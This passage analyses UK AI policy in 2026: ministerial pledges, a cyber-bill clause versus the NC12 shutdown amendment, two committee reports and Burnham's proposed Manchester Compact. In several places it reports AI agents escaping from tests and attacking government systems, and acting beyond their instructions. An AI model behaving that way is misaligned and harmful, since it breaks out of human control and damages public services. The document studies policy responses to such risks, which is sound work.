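On 12 October, soon after dismissing calls for a bill at the conference, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He was speaking at a science incubator run by Imperial College London. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes his advice to AI companies, which he had no power to enforce: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

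Narayan gave Parliament the details in a written statement the same day:

- **Cyber defence.** Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of government software code, across 18 departments. He extended the programme.
- **Incidents involving agents.** AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry were working out how the government should respond if agents caused serious harm.
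- **Essential services.** Ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses.
- **Verification.** The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check what AI companies say about their systems.

Only the first of these was under way as a programme. Ministers were still planning, considering or exploring the others. The figure of 1,352 does not distinguish serious weaknesses from trivial ones. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

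The incident planning is close to what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had proposed a year earlier. The Cabinet Office also reasoned similarly that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

Narayan wrote in the statement that ministers had spent weeks talking to the laboratories and the American government, at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, in order for AISI "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the need for weeks of diplomacy suggests that this access was not secure. A law requiring companies to submit their models would have given AISI a stronger position, at least with companies that wanted to sell in Britain.

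Narayan mentioned present harms, including deepfake fraud and tools that turn photographs into fake nudes, but nearly all his new measures concerned cyber attacks and agents. The government's 2023 definition of AI safety was much broader, covering the prevention and mitigation of both accidental and deliberate harms. Rough (2026) set out that definition for MPs in *AI safety*, a briefing published the same day.

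### The government's clause and NC12

A week later, on 19 October, ministers turned one of the measures they were considering into an amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

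Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the bill as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The bill covers essential services and their critical suppliers. If an energy company or a datacentre depends on a model, Smith argues, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it has no office in Britain.

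The two descriptions are compatible, because officials investigating an incident would need to look inside the company whose agent caused it. The regulations would determine what ministers could do before an incident.

NC12, the amendment that ControlAI had helped Alex Sobel draft in March, was meant to let ministers shut down datacentres and the AI systems in them during an emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). Both accounts of the government's clause describe it as being about information and testing, and neither mentions a power to switch anything off. The clause could let officials find a fault before it caused a catastrophe, but they would still lack the power Sobel wanted if a catastrophe happened anyway.

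The clauses also differ in whom they bind. NC12 is aimed at datacentres in Britain, which British officials can visit, while the government's clause is aimed at developers, who understand the models much better but are mostly in California or China. Ministers could fine a developer that refused an inspection, or perhaps create difficulties for its British customers, but Britain would suffer if the company withdrew its model. Smith points out that a country without its own general-purpose models depends on access to other people's.

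The government's clause reaches developers only through the services that depend on them. Like NC12, it would therefore not cover a company that was training a dangerous model in private and supplied nobody in Britain.

Smith also objected that AI rules could delay or prevent model releases. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law at the time, so the 7% must have had other causes, such as older laws or companies' commercial choices. The four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the possible effect of strict AI rules, though some of that gap may have other causes too.

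Her complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Sobel published NC12 three months before MPs debated the bill in detail. Ministers introduced their clause after that debate, at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, and Smith expected it to get only one day of real scrutiny. Safety advocates had spent two years asking Parliament to take AI seriously, but Parliament had little time to examine the first significant power over AI developers.

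### Two committees ask for a law

MPs and peers on two committees wanted much more than a clause in a cyber bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, reported first, six days after he introduced his bill to prohibit superintelligence. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mostly about other harms. It describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, systems for profiling prisoners that affect Black and minority ethnic people most, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and cameras that recognise faces in public places without consent.

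The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their products. It wanted whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. Heaton summarises the remedy as a law with heavier duties for riskier uses, and a single independent regulator that people could complain to. This is close to the broad law that the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted since 2024. The committee's chair was also Parliament's leading campaigner against superintelligence, which suggests that politicians don't have to choose between the two camps.

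The second report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on 18 November and covered frontier AI. It came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs scrutinise the new business department. The committee began by calculating, from OECD estimates of AI's effect on productivity, that AI could add between about £12 billion and £38 billion a year to British output. It then argued that Britain would get these benefits only if people trusted AI, and that agents breaking out of tests and into government systems had damaged that trust. These incidents gave Ada's argument about trust a more concrete basis than opinion polls.

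The MPs praised AISI but said that its work depended on voluntary cooperation. Suppose AISI tests a model and concludes that its safeguards are inadequate, and the company disagrees. At present the company decides whether to release it. The committee thought that decisions about acceptable risk should rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and it identified ten gaps in the law. Safety organisations had already asked for something similar in seven of the ten:

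| Gap identified by the committee | Earlier demands |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Governments promised thresholds at the Seoul summit in 2024 |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Ada and CLTR, 2024 |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Ada and CLTR, 2023 |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | CLTR on reporting large training runs; ControlAI and PauseAI UK on limits or a pause |
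| No proof of safety before release | Ada, with "safe before sale" |
| No compulsory incident reporting | CLTR, 2025 |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ada on blocking releases; CLTR and ControlAI on emergencies |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Not a main demand of these groups |
| Weak liability and redress | CLTR on liability, 2023 |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Not a main demand of these groups |

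The gap on irreversible release matters most for openly released models. The committee noted that these models are cheap and easy to adopt, and that Chinese developers were producing more of them.

The MPs did not think one law could fill all ten gaps, so they suggested five approaches that would have to work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Unlike the targeted rules, the duty to prevent harm would cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. It would also leave developers less certain about what the law required, which was one of the objections to regulation in 2025.

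A month after ministers introduced their clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed access to models and the power to halt deployment as missing. If the clause gave ministers everything Smith feared, the committee would probably have treated the problem as closer to being solved, although the MPs may have been ignoring a bill that had not yet become law.

### Burnham's answer

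Burnham set out his position on 30 November, twelve days after the committee reported. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he warned senior MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems came close to being able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. This is the strongest warning about AI from a British prime minister so far, but the account mentions neither the committee's report nor a bill on frontier AI.

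Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, with four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. The second and third address gaps that the committee wanted British law to fill. Burnham proposed to fill them by international agreement, and in the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Rishi Sunak had relied on much the same combination at Bletchley.

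At home, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he would chair, and said the government would pass the cyber bill. He was also dealing with a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. It exposed a gap in the bill, which toughened the rules for hospitals, energy companies, water companies and datacentres but did not cover government services, which the agents abroad had been attacking. Ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether to include them.

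### What caused the change

The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than more persuasive advocacy, led the government to act. By June 2026 ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers for about nineteen months, but MPs still finished their detailed work on the cyber bill without voting on NC12. That summer, AI agents escaped from tests and attacked government systems, and Britain changed its prime minister. In October the government introduced its own clause.

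Those two events are difficult to separate because both began in July. The best clue is Narayan, who was AI minister under both prime ministers. In May he was pointing to the government's existing measures. By October he was preparing for agents that act beyond their instructions. His views may not have changed much, so the most likely explanations are the news and the change of prime minister. Burnham showed little interest in AI safety in his first week, before the reports multiplied, which makes the change of prime minister a less likely explanation. He may still have been freer than Starmer to change direction, because he had not made AI the centre of his plan for growth. The G20 presidency would have given any prime minister a reason to look for an international cause.

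Burnham cited AISI and the heads of AI companies when he explained his alarm. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. This suggests that researchers inside the state influenced him more directly than campaigners outside it, although ministers do not always name the people who persuade them.

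Advocates had a clearer effect on Parliament. Sobel had worked with ControlAI on an amendment and a bill, and when the incidents happened, some MPs and peers already knew the subject and had legislative text ready. The committee's ten gaps overlap with earlier demands, which is consistent with that influence but does not prove it. Compulsory incident reporting is an obvious idea to anyone who knows how aviation works, so an official at the National Cyber Security Centre could have thought of it without reading CLTR's report.

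Most plausibly, the incidents made ministers act, while advocates helped determine what Parliament asked them to do. Better evidence could overturn this account, and early drafts of the government's clause would be the most useful. If officials were working on the clause before July, the policy already existed and the incidents gave ministers an occasion to introduce it. The question would then be who had asked for it. Published records of ministers' meetings that summer and autumn would show whether safety groups had gained access they lacked in 2025.

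Agents also attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada, so if incidents alone were enough to change policy, both countries should have taken similar steps at about the same time. Canada is a weaker test because ControlAI has been briefing lawmakers there too. Within Westminster, a researcher could compare how often AI was raised after the incidents by MPs whom ControlAI had briefed before July and by MPs of the same party and seniority whom it had not. This comparison would also be imperfect, since MPs who accept a briefing are probably more interested in AI to begin with.

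### The 2025 decisions that still stand

Most of what ministers decided in early 2025 was still in place at the end of November 2026. AISI was still called the AI Security Institute. Neither Narayan's statement nor Burnham's four guardrails mentioned bias, so the work Kyle had ruled out in Munich had not come back. The government still saw AI as a way to get what Narayan called "good growth", and the datacentres in Matt Clifford's Action Plan were still part of that ambition. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration mattered little once it had signed the successor in New Delhi, and Burnham was now trying to write a stronger agreement himself.

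The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to AISI. Ministers had still not carried out their January 2025 promise to make AISI a statutory body, and the department that made the promise no longer existed.
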